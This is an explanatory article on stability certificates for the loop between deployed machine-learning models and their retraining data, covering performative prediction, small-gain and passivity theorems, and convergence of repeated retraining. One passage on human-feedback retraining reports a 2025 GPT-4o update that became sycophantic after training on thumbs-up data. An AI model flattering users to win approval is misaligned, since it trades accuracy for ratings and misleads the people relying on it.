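# Stability certificates for the loop between deployed models and their retraining data

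## How does a deployed model shape its own retraining data?

A machine-learning model is trained on records of what people have done, and once deployed, it changes what they do next. Suppose a video platform's model predicts that visitors will watch a certain clip for a long time. The platform shows the clip prominently, visitors spend longer on it, and the platform logs the longer viewing times. When the company trains a new model on those logs, the new model partly learns the effects of the old one. This cycle of deployment, changed behaviour and retraining is called the retraining loop.

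Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry that predictions change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it. Predictions can also make themselves more accurate. People tend to click on what a platform recommends because the platform shows it to them, whereas a forecast of light traffic tends to become wrong as drivers switch to the quiet road. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then some forecast equals the outcome it causes, just as an unbroken line drawn across a square from its left edge to its right edge must touch the diagonal. They proved that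 such a forecast exists, but not that a company would reach it by repeatedly retraining its model.

Control theory, the engineering study of feedback, deals with that kind of question. Its input-output branch bounds a loop's behaviour using a few numbers that describe each component, without a full model of the component's internals. This is useful here because nobody has an equation for several million viewers, but someone might be able to measure how strongly they respond. A stability certificate for a retraining loop would be a proof, from stated and checkable assumptions, that every trajectory of the loop stays bounded or converges.

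### The loop as two blocks

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The retraining loop connects two such systems, a response block and a training block, and cutting either connection leaves an open loop. The response block contains people and the content they produce. It takes in a deployed model and puts out data such as clicks, viewing times, ratings or web pages. The training block takes in those data and puts out the next model.

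Some retraining data, such as a newly licensed archive, do not depend on the model. Tastes also change with the seasons and the news, and training on a finite number of records adds sampling noise. Control engineers call unwanted outside inputs like these disturbances, and FBSwiki defines a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Through feedback, sampling noise in one round can affect the model, then the behaviour, and then the data for the next round.

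The response block covers several kinds of feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops in them by what a model's decision affects. A decision can affect who uses the system. For example, people with a foreign accent get poor service from a voice assistant and stop using it, so its later training data come mostly from native speakers. A decision can also affect the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. It can change a measurement without changing anyone's interests, because the time someone spends on an item depends on whether the platform showed it. It can alter the outcome, as when a lender charges a doubtful borrower more interest and makes default more likely. Finally, it can determine which outcomes are observed, since the lender sees repayment only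 from people who received a loan.

These routes often operate together, so a bound on the response block has to cover their combined effect. Pagan and colleagues point out that an altered outcome closes a loop only if someone reuses it, for example as training data. A company's choice of training data is therefore part of the loop's design.

Input-output theory assigns each component a gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify its input, and an incremental gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. Both depend on the norm, the rule used to measure a signal's size. Multiplying the gains around the loop gives the loop gain, ρ. If a one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most 0.6 units, and a one-unit change in the data moves the next model by at most 1.5 units, then a difference between two models shrinks to at most 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9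 times its original size after one round. Under conditions on the components, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the loop gain is below 1.

The data signal is a distribution rather than a single number, so measuring the response block's gain requires a distance between distributions. Work on retraining usually uses the Wasserstein-1 distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For example, viewing sessions might last either 2 or 10 minutes, with 70% short under the old model and 50% short under the new one. Matching the new distribution means shifting 20% of the sessions by 8 minutes, so the distance is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 minutes. If the long sessions lasted only 4 minutes, the same 20% would shift by 2 minutes, for a distance of 0.4 minutes.

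Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the response block as a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The map's incremental gain is its sensitivity L. Replacing one model with another moves the distribution, measured by the distance introduced above, by at most L times the distance between the models' parameters.

### One clip, one number

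Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. Let x(t) be the predicted viewing time, in minutes, for a single clip in round t. The time that visitors actually spend has a component that depends on the clip alone, which Hardt interprets as something like its quality. This is the stable signal, s. The prediction contributes as well, because a high prediction earns the clip a better place on the screen. Call that contribution b·x(t), where b is the feedback coefficient. A least-squares fit on plentiful data returns the average viewing time, so the next prediction is

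x(t+1) = s + b·x(t).

The response block has an incremental gain of |b|. The training block copies the average, so its gain is 1. The loop gain is therefore |b|.

A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. Setting x = s + b·x gives x\* = s/(1 − b), provided b is not 1. Subtracting this equation from the update shows that each round multiplies the gap between x(t) and x\* by b, so after t rounds the gap is bᵗ times its original size. The loop therefore converges to x\* from any starting point exactly when |b| is below 1. The table uses s = 2 minutes and starts from a prediction of zero.

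| b | Predictions in rounds 1 to 5 (minutes) | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.88 | 4 | settles quickly |
| 0.9 | 2, 3.8, 5.42, 6.88, 8.19 | 20 | settles slowly |
| 1.1 | 2, 4.2, 6.62, 9.28, 12.21 | −20 | grows without limit |
| −1 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | alternates forever |
| −1.1 | 2, −0.2, 2.22, −0.44, 2.49 | 0.95 | swings ever more widely |

For b = 0.5 and b = 0.9 the update is a contraction, which means it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. If one copy of the loop starts at 0 minutes and another at 40, then with b = 0.5 they are 20 minutes apart after one round and 10 after two. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a complete space (one without missing points) has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. For example, when a street map lies on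 the ground in the city it depicts, exactly one point of the map is directly above the place it represents.

When b = 1.1, a fixed point still exists mathematically, at −20 minutes, but every round pushes the prediction further from it. When b = 1, there is no fixed point, and the prediction rises by 2 minutes a round. In these runaway cases, the equation eventually gives impossible values. With b = 1.1, the predicted viewing time for one clip exceeds the 1,440 minutes in a day at round 46, and with b = −1.1 it goes negative in round 2. Real viewers' behavior would depart from the straight line well before round 46, so a coefficient above 1 is best read as a sign that small predictions will grow, without indicating where they will stop.

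The value of b also affects how quickly the loop settles. Closing 95% of the distance to its resting point takes 5 rounds when b = 0.5 and 29 rounds when b = 0.9, which is nearly two and a half years for a company that retrains monthly. Over the first few rounds, the predictions for b = 0.9 and b = 1.1 look very similar, so an analyst with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

If an outside error of up to w minutes enters in every round, a loop with |b| below 1 ends up within w/(1 − |b|) minutes of its fixed point. An error of at most 0.1 minutes per round can therefore shift the prediction by up to 0.2 minutes when b = 0.5, and by up to 1 minute when b = 0.9.

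### Bounded, convergent, good

People often say "stable" when they mean one of three things. A loop is bounded if its trajectories stay within a finite range, and convergent if they settle on a particular value. The third meaning is that this value is good, and judging that requires a standard from outside the loop.

The row for b = −1 shows that a bounded prediction need not converge: it stays between 0 and 2 minutes but never settles. A platform in this state would promote a clip, see poor results, demote it, see good results and promote it again, indefinitely. A proof of boundedness would be enough to rule out runaway growth, but the alternation might still ruin the product.

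The row for b = 0.9 shows that convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. The loop meets every condition for a certificate, because its gain is below 1 and it converges to a single fixed point from any start. That fixed point is 20 minutes, ten times the stable signal. The logs would not reveal a fault, because the model predicts 20 minutes and visitors watch for 20 minutes on average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, and they find echo chambers "an apt metaphor" for such points, since the data never contradict the model.

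Whether 20 minutes is a bad result depends on what the platform needs. If every clip had the same b, the loop would multiply all their viewing times by the same factor and preserve their order, which might be enough for a platform that only needs a ranking. But clips can have different coefficients. Suppose a second clip has a stable signal of 3 minutes and a coefficient of 0.5, because its position on the screen matters less. It settles at 6 minutes. The platform then ranks the first clip, whose stable signal is 2 minutes, far above the second, even though the loop converges and its predictions are accurate.

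### Three loops in use

Recommender systems, which choose the items that each user sees, are the closest real systems to the watch-time example. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items receive feedback. Users may also change their preferences in response to what they see. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for live-stream advertising from the Chinese company Kuaishou. It periodically generates fresh candidates with the current model and adjusts the model using observed behaviour and commercial value. The engineers alternate these updates with ordinary supervised training, because continuous updating can destabilize the model. They report a 16.1% rise in revenue over the previous production system, which is good evidence that the recommender increases sales but little evidence of how the loop will develop.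 A certificate would have to specify the quantity it bounds, such as viewing time per user, a measured upper limit on how much behaviour changes when the ranking changes, and the range of tastes and catalogues for which that limit holds.

Generative models are trained on their own output less directly, through the public web. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses the term "data feedback" for cases where past model outputs influence later training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. It ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected ones. These figures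 count pages with any such text, and developers filter what they crawl, so 24% does not measure the synthetic share of any training set. A certificate would need that share for each retraining round. It would also have to specify which distance between generated and human text it bounds, and how much error each round adds by training on a finite sample.

A model retrained on human feedback shapes its own training data through the reactions its outputs receive. Developers convert these reactions into a reward, a score that training makes the model more likely to earn. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model this way and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, the 29 rounds of the watch-time example would take about six days. Approval can also diverge from quality.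 In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the feedback signal was probably one of several causes, and users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it. A certificate for such a loop would have to treat the conversion of reactions into reward as part of the training block, with its own gain. It would also have to state how far approval can drift from quality, because a proof that approval ratings converge would have covered the sycophantic model too.

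## What do input-output stability theorems guarantee?

The watch-time loop is easy to analyse because it has a one-line equation, but input-output stability theory deals with loops whose equations nobody can write down. In *Input–Output Stability*, Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) trace the theory to the feedback amplifier that Harold Black developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927, and to the tests Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode worked out there for linear circuits. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, George Zames, Irwin Sandberg and Vasile Popov extended the approach to nonlinear systems.

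### Signals, causal blocks and well-posed loops

A signal is a whole history, such as the sequence of models a company deploys or the sequence of datasets it collects. A norm is a single number that measures the size of that history. The sup norm is the largest absolute value in any round, and the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The signal 3, −4, 0, 0, … has a sup norm of 4 and a 2-norm of 5.

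A block, or operator, turns an input history into an output history. It is causal if its output up to any round depends only on inputs up to that round. Its gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all nonzero input histories of finite size. This definition assumes that a zero input gives a zero output, so the signals in a retraining loop have to be deviations from a reference, such as a baseline model and the data it produces.

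With disturbances included, the retraining loop is a pair of equations:

y = R(x) + v

x = A(y) + w

Here x is the history of models and y is the history of data. For now, the data are vectors of summary statistics, such as the average viewing time of each clip. R is the response block and A is the training block. Outside errors enter the data as v and the model as w, which also includes the starting model.

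Jönsson (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, calls such a loop well-posed if, for any disturbances, its equations have a solution over every finite stretch of time and that solution depends causally on the disturbances. Teel and colleagues give an example that is not well-posed, in which two blocks each copy their input instantly. The equations are then y = x + v and x = y + w, which have no solution unless v + w = 0. In one of Jönsson's examples, the loop's signal follows the tangent function and reaches infinity after about 1.57 units of time, so there is no later behaviour to bound.

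Another of Jönsson's examples has an algebraic solution that no real loop would reach. The equation y = 1 − 2y gives y = 1/3, but a physical loop has some delay, and updating y(t+1) = 1 − 2y(t) from zero gives 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on. Including the delay in the equations avoids mistaking 1/3 for the loop's behavior. It also makes well-posedness easy to check for a loop that retrains in rounds. Each model depends only on data that already exist, so if every training run returns one definite model, the whole history is determined round by round.

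### The small-gain theorem

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, Zames (1966) proved that a feedback loop is bounded if its open-loop gain is below 1, even if its blocks are nonlinear or change over time. In the form that textbooks now use, a well-posed loop of two causal blocks with finite gains γ₁ and γ₂ is stable if the loop gain ρ = γ₁γ₂ is below 1. Stable here means that the size of every internal signal is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the disturbances.

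The proof takes a few lines. Let γ₁ be the gain of the response block and γ₂ the gain of the training block, and write ‖x‖ₙ for the size of the first n rounds of x. Because the blocks are causal, their gain bounds also hold over the first n rounds, so

‖y‖ₙ ≤ γ₁‖x‖ₙ + ‖v‖ₙ

‖x‖ₙ ≤ γ₂‖y‖ₙ + ‖w‖ₙ

Substituting the bound on x into the bound on y gives

‖y‖ₙ ≤ ρ‖y‖ₙ + ‖v‖ₙ + γ₁‖w‖ₙ

Since ρ is below 1, subtracting ρ‖y‖ₙ from both sides and dividing by 1 − ρ gives

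‖y‖ₙ ≤ (‖v‖ₙ + γ₁‖w‖ₙ) / (1 − ρ)

and the same steps for the model give

‖x‖ₙ ≤ (‖w‖ₙ + γ₂‖v‖ₙ) / (1 − ρ)

The argument stops at round n because the subtraction only makes sense for finite quantities, and to assume in advance that the full histories have finite size would be close to assuming stability. Well-posedness guarantees finite size up to round n. The constants don't depend on n, so the bounds hold for as long as the loop runs. (Zames himself did not assume causality. He measured gain on truncated signals, which can give larger values than the later definition, as Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara, in *Causality of General Input-Output Systems and Extended Small-Gain Theorem*, explain.)

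In the earlier example, with a response gain of 0.6, a training gain of 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) is 10. An error of at most 1 unit per round in the data can therefore push the data up to 10 units from the reference, and the model up to 15. An error of the same size in the model can push the model up to 10 units away and the data up to 6.

Simple loops can reach these worst cases. If both blocks multiply by positive constants and the data error is always 1, the data settle at y = 10, the solution of y = 0.9y + 1. The factor also rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. If the true response gain were 0.66 rather than 0.6, a 10% error, the loop gain would be 0.99 and the factor would rise from 10 to 100, making the guarantee ten times weaker.

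The choice of norm affects both the gain and the promise. Suppose viewers react to a change in ranking over three rounds, with half the effect in the current round, half in the next, and then a reversal of the same size as they tire:

y(t) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t−1) − 0.5x(t−2)

In the sup norm, the gain of such a block is the sum of the absolute weights, 1.5. In the 2-norm, the gain is the largest factor by which the block can amplify a steady oscillation. The worst oscillation here repeats every four rounds and gives a gain of √5/2, or about 1.12. If the training block multiplies its input by 0.8, the loop gain is 1.2 in the sup norm and 0.89 in the 2-norm, so only the 2-norm gives a certificate. A sup-norm certificate would have bounded the deviation in every round. The 2-norm certificate bounds the sum of squared deviations up to each round, and hence the typical deviation in terms of the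 typical disturbance, but it allows occasional spikes. Jönsson advises choosing the norm based on the requirements on the real system.

### Incremental gain and convergence

A loop with ρ below 1 can still have more than one resting point. Suppose people watch a clip for 6 minutes without promotion, and the platform promotes it only when its predicted viewing time reaches 10 minutes. Promotion adds half of the predicted time to the actual viewing time, so the promotion rule has a gain of 0.5, and the theorem bounds a loop that starts from zero by 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 minutes. If the first prediction is zero, the loop settles at 6 minutes and the platform never promotes the clip. If the first prediction is 20, the loop goes to 16, 14, 13 and 12.5, and approaches 12. Both outcomes are bounded, and the first model determines which one occurs.

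A bound on incremental gain, which compares the outputs for two different inputs, rules this out. In the promotion example, the incremental gain is infinite, because predictions of 9.99 and 10 minutes lead to additions of 0 and 5 minutes. Zames's paper gives counterparts of its theorems for continuity, which is the incremental property. The proof is the one above, applied to the difference between two runs of the same loop. If ρ is now the product of the incremental gains and is below 1, then

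‖y − y′‖ₙ ≤ (‖v − v′‖ₙ + γ₁‖w − w′‖ₙ) / (1 − ρ)

If two runs have the same disturbances and differ only in their starting model, the right-hand side in the 2-norm stays below a fixed number for every n. The gap between the runs therefore has a finite sum of squares, so it must shrink to zero.

For a loop of memoryless blocks, this reduces to Banach's contraction theorem. Without disturbances, x(t+1) = A(R(x(t))), and each round shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times its previous value. On a complete space, the models therefore converge to a single fixed point. The argument uses only distances, so it also applies when the data are distributions. The standard condition for repeated retraining to converge is a condition on a loop gain of this kind.

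In that simple case, control theory adds no new convergence result to Banach's. It helps with more complicated loops, because a block can respond to several past inputs, like the viewers who tire, and still have a single gain. The theorems also account for disturbances and give an explicit bound on their effect. Each block has its own bound, so different teams can establish the bounds separately. If a company changes its training method, it needs a new value for γ₂ but can keep γ₁, provided the people and their range of behaviour are the same.

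### Passivity and dissipativity

Gain measures the size of a response but not its direction. Passivity takes direction into account, and it can certify loops with very large gains. A block is passive if the running total of its input times its output is never negative. The name comes from circuits, where voltage times current is power, and a passive component never gives out more energy than it has absorbed. A resistor is passive however large its resistance. Jönsson proves that a model of friction is passive even though its gain is infinite. The gain is infinite because a short push can leave the surfaces strained, so a finite input produces a force that never dies away.

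The passivity theorem concerns negative feedback, in which one block's output counts against the other's input. Let e = u − H₂(x) and x = H₁(e), where u is an outside input. Assume H₂ is passive and H₁ is output strictly passive, so that its total of products is at least ε‖x‖² for some positive ε. Writing ⟨u, x⟩ for the total of the products of u and x,

⟨u, x⟩ = ⟨e, x⟩ + ⟨H₂(x), x⟩ ≥ ε‖x‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨u, x⟩ is at most ‖u‖‖x‖. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives ‖x‖ ≤ ‖u‖/ε, a bound that does not involve the gain of H₂.

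Suppose a traffic app forecasts a delay of x minutes on a road, where the delay would be s if the forecast were zero. Each extra minute of forecast delay sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the true delay by 3 minutes, so the true delay is s − 3x. The app continuously adjusts its forecast towards the delay it observes, at a rate equal to the current error. This adjustment has a gain of 1, so the loop gain is 3, which is too large for the small-gain theorem to apply. But the adjustment is output strictly passive with ε = 1, and the drivers' reaction is passive. The forecast's 2-norm over any period is therefore at most that of s, and the bound would be the same if drivers reacted thirty times as strongly. If s is constant, the forecast settles at s/4.

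This certificate depends on timing. If the app instead replaces its forecast once a round with the last observed delay, then x(t+1) = s − 3x(t), and the error triples and changes sign every round. A one-round delay is not passive, because when its input alternates between 1 and −1, its output always has the opposite sign to its current input. Moving only a fraction η of the way each round multiplies the error by 1 − 4η, so the forecast converges again when η is below one half. Delay does not affect whether the small-gain theorem applies, because shifting a signal in time does not make it larger.

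Jan Willems put gain and passivity into a common framework, dissipativity, in the 1970s. *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) defines a system as dissipative if it has a storage function, a nonnegative function of its internal state, that rises over any period by no more than the total of the supply rate, a chosen function of the input u and output y. A system that is dissipative with the supply rate uy is passive, and one that is dissipative with γ²u² − y² has a gain of at most γ. In the traffic app, x²/2 is the storage function for the forecast adjustment.

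Storage functions make it easy to combine systems. If the supplies of two connected systems add up to zero or less, their total storage cannot rise, which bounds their states. Takaba and Willems identify this principle as the basis of the small-gain theorem, the passivity theorem and integral quadratic constraints.

### Integral quadratic constraints

An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality about a block's input u and output y that involves only their squares and products, summed over all time. "The gain is at most 1" is such a constraint, because it means that the sum of u² − y² is never negative. Passivity is another. The general form can also weight frequencies differently, so it can describe, for example, a block that responds weakly to slow changes and strongly to fast ones.

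*System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) splits a loop into a linear block G and a block Δ that contains everything nonlinear, uncertain or changing. It proves stability from three conditions. The loop must be well-posed when Δ is scaled by any factor τ between 0 and 1. Every scaled Δ must satisfy a chosen integral quadratic constraint. G must violate that constraint by a fixed margin at every frequency, so that no sustained signal is compatible with both blocks. The proof starts at τ = 0, where the loop has no feedback and is trivially stable. The conditions give a bound on the signals that is the same for every τ, so the proof can raise τ in steps of a fixed size until it reaches 1.

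Each additional fact about Δ adds a constraint, and a computer can search for a weighted combination of these constraints that proves stability. The extra constraints can help a lot. Megretski and Rantzer analyse how large the feedback strength k can be in a loop where a saturation element clips signals beyond ±1 and passes smaller ones unchanged.

| Test | What it uses about the saturation | Certified range without delay |
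|---|---|---|
| Small gain | output never exceeds input | k below 1.37 |
| Circle criterion | output also has the sign of the input | k below 8.12 |
| Popov criterion | also that the rule does not change over time | k below 8.90 |
| Zames–Falb | also that it is increasing and symmetric | every positive k |

The loop is stable for every positive k, and the small-gain test gives a limit of 1.37 only because it uses so little information about the loop. But that limit holds for any delay in the loop, while the other three limits assume no delay.

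### Input-to-state stability

The bounds so far treat the starting point as one more disturbance and assume that amplification is proportional to size. Input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, relaxes both. A system has this property if its state x(t) always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The term β depends on the starting point and decays to zero over time. The gain function γ is zero at zero and increases with the disturbance, but it need not be linear. For example, in the watch-time loop with |b| below 1, the shrinking initial gap gives β and the error bound w/(1 − |b|) gives γ.

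When the gains are nonlinear, the small-gain condition applies to the composition of the two gain functions. Applying one block's gain function to a signal size r, and then the other's, must give a result smaller than r for every positive r. Teel and colleagues prove an input-output version that also requires a margin on both gain functions that grows without limit as signals grow. When the gain functions are linear, the condition reduces to ρ below 1.

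One example connects a block whose output grows exponentially with its input to a block that saturates. The classical theorem doesn't apply because the exponential block has no finite gain in the ordinary sense. The saturating block's output never exceeds a limit c, and the exponential block turns an input of c into ε(eᶜ − 1), where ε sets its strength. The loop is stable if that value is below 1, which for c = 2 means ε below about 0.157. Many human responses also saturate (daily viewing time, for example, can't exceed 24 hours), so a saturating gain function describes them more naturally than a constant gain.

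### Certificates for learning algorithms

Control theorists have applied these tools to machine learning, but mostly to the optimization algorithm inside the training block, with the data held fixed. One such algorithm, gradient descent, lowers a loss f by repeatedly replacing x with x minus a step size times the slope of f at x. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, treat gradient descent as a feedback loop between the slope and the update rule.

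Splitting the loop into the update rule and the gradient fails, because the update rule accumulates its inputs indefinitely and so has infinite gain. Hu and Lessard instead split it into a gradient step and a delay. Suppose the curvature of f lies between positive constants m and M, and the step size is 2/(M + m). The first block maps the current error to the error after a full gradient step, with gain at most (M − m)/(M + m). The second block is a one-step delay with gain 1. The loop gain is therefore below 1, so the error stays bounded.

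The rate at which the error shrinks can be found by dividing the signal at step t by rᵗ, for some r below 1. If the rescaled signal stays bounded, the original decays at least as fast as rᵗ. Rescaling changes the gain of the delay from 1 to 1/r, so the small-gain condition holds for every r above (M − m)/(M + m). With m = 1 and M = 9, this bound is 0.8, so each step removes about a fifth of the error. The bound matches the known rate for gradient descent, and the proof also covers some nonconvex losses.

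A year earlier, Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard had used integral quadratic constraints for the same purpose. According to Hu and Lessard, this approach computes convergence rates numerically using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. It is useful for algorithms with memory, whose behaviour is harder to predict. For example, the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, is very fast on quadratic losses but can fail to converge on other strongly convex losses.

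*Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (Anagnostides and Panageas, 2021) extends the small-gain proof to optimistic gradient descent, which also uses the previous gradient and is popular for problems where one player minimizes what another maximizes. The paper also covers the case where an adversary corrupts each observed gradient by an amount proportional to its size. The corruption changes only the gain of the gradient block, so the analysis of the algorithm still applies. A retraining loop would need to reuse analysis in this way, since the people in it and the training method may change at different times.

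Such certificates can limit a model's performance. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, certify a neural network that controls a machine. They scale down the weights in each layer until the product of the layers' largest amplifications and the machine's gain is below 1. They call this condition "highly conservative" and warn that it may leave the controller too weak to perform well. It also excludes machines without a finite gain, such as an inverted pendulum, which falls over if left alone. They therefore propose a second method that guarantees stability only near an operating point but permits a more capable controller.

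### What the user must supply

A certificate is valid only if its two gains use matching norms. If the response gain measures shifts in the data by Wasserstein-1 distance, the training gain must measure its input by the same distance, or the product of the gains is meaningless. The choice of units doesn't affect the product, because switching from minutes to hours divides one gain by 60 and multiplies the other by 60.

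Each gain must be a true upper bound over every condition the loop can reach. An average effect from an experiment is not enough, because a few users or rankings may respond far more strongly. Obtaining a valid bound from real data is a separate problem. A bound that holds only over a limited range can still be useful if the disturbances are small. Suppose a loop updates once a round, its gain of 0.9 holds for deviations of up to 20 minutes, and errors are at most 2 minutes per round. A deviation within the range leads to at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 minutes in the next round, so a loop that starts within the range stays there. With errors of up to 3 minutes, the same calculation gives 21 minutes, so the gain outside the range also matters. General theorems for bounds with a limited range are scarce, and Hilborne, Lanzon and Khong (2024) found only a few earlier attempts to define or prove local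 input-output stability.

The user must also show that the loop is well-posed. For retraining in rounds, this mostly means that training returns a definite model from any dataset the loop can produce.

If the loop gain is 1 or more, the small-gain theorem does not determine whether the loop is stable. The traffic app has a loop gain of 3 and settles, and the saturation loop is stable far beyond the limit of 1.37. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a partial converse, in which a modified small-gain condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability against every perturbation in certain classes. So when the only thing known about a block is an upper limit on its gain, failing the condition can mean that some block within that limit would destabilize the loop. Whether the actual block would do so depends on properties that its gain doesn't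 capture, such as the direction and timing of its response and whether it saturates.

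## When does repeated retraining settle down?

The watch-time loop settles when its single feedback coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Most models have many parameters, though, and deploying one shifts a whole distribution of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found a condition for this general case in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field and lent its title to the later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. They describe the loop as repeated risk minimization. A company deploys a model with parameters θ, the population responds with data distributed as D(θ), and the company then deploys whichever model fits those data best. Writing G(θ) for that best fit, the loop is

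θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)).

A model θ is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged, which is written G(θ) = θ. "Best fit" means the lowest average loss, where the loss penalizes the model's error on one record. The framework also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem uses three constants. The first is the sensitivity L of the distribution map, with data shifts measured in Wasserstein-1 distance, as before.

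The other two describe the loss. Its gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to the parameters, and β limits how much that gradient changes when a record moves by one unit. The constant γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, a property called strong convexity. If a model is a distance d from the best fit, the average gradient there has size at least γd. (In this section γ stands for curvature and not for a gain.)

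Under these assumptions, any two deployed models θ and φ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖, where ρ = Lβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable model. Retraining converges to it from any starting model, and after t rounds the error is at most ρᵗ times the initial error.

The proof looks at one model, G(φ), on two sets of data.

1. On the data from φ, G(φ) is the best fit, so the average gradient there is zero.
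2. On the data from θ, the best fit is G(θ). Strong convexity therefore makes the average gradient at G(φ) at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
3. Only the data differ between steps 1 and 2. If the two distributions are a Wasserstein-1 distance W apart, switching between them changes the average gradient by at most βW.
4. By the definition of sensitivity, W is at most L‖θ − φ‖.

Together these give γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βL‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ proves the claim. This version assumes the best fit does not lie on the edge of the permitted parameter range, but the original proof also covers best fits on the edge.

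As an example, let β = 2 and γ = 1, so that the theorem applies when L is below 0.5.

| Sensitivity L | ρ | Rounds to halve the error | Rounds to cut it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 35 | 228 |

These are upper limits, and a real loop may settle faster. The limits rise quickly as L approaches the threshold. Raising L from 0.45 to 0.49 makes the guaranteed halving time five times longer.

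### The proof as a small-gain argument

Steps 1 to 3 show that if two data distributions are a distance W apart, wherever the data came from, the models that fit them best are at most (β/γ)W apart. So β/γ is an incremental gain for the training block. L is the incremental gain of the response block, and the theorem requires the product of these two gains to be below 1.

This reading is an interpretation, since Perdomo and colleagues state their result as a contraction and do not mention blocks or gains. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, come closer to it by describing a training method with two numbers: τ, the distance the updated model moves per unit shift in the data, and q, the fraction of the old error that remains after an update on fixed data. Each round then multiplies the error by q + Lτ. A full refit ignores the previous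 model, so q = 0, τ = β/γ, and the factor is again ρ.

Separating the gains makes it easy to account for disturbances. Suppose sampling noise or seasonal change moves the data by up to w each round. Training turns this into a parameter error of up to (β/γ)w, and feedback multiplies that error by up to 1/(1 − ρ). With β/γ = 2 and w = 0.1, the model ends up within 0.5 of the stable one when ρ = 0.6, and within 2 when ρ = 0.9.

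The stable model can also move as tastes change. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) shows that there is exactly one stable model at each moment under the same kind of condition. If the stable model moves by at most d per round, the model produced by full retraining eventually stays within d/(1 − ρ) of it.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that a company cannot lower ρ by rescaling its parameters. Doubling every parameter halves L but doubles β/γ, so ρ stays the same. The company can lower ρ by changing the loss. In the watch-time loop with s = 2 and b = 0.9, suppose the platform minimizes half the squared error plus a penalty of 0.25x² on the prediction x. The penalty raises γ from 1 to 1.5 and so lowers ρ from 0.9 to 0.6. The loop then converges faster, but it settles at a prediction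 of 3.3 minutes while visitors watch for 5, so the prediction remains a third too low.

### Why each assumption matters

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one assumption is dropped. One example without strong convexity has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, an outcome y = Lθ, and a loss of yθ. The loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero. If the deployed θ is slightly positive, y is positive too, and the best fit is θ = −1. Then y becomes negative, and the best fit is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if L is only 0.001. The model at θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

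In gain terms, β/γ is infinite because a tiny change in the data can move the best fit across the whole range. Adding a penalty of (α/2)θ² fixes this. The best fit becomes −(L/α)θ, so the loop converges when L is below α.

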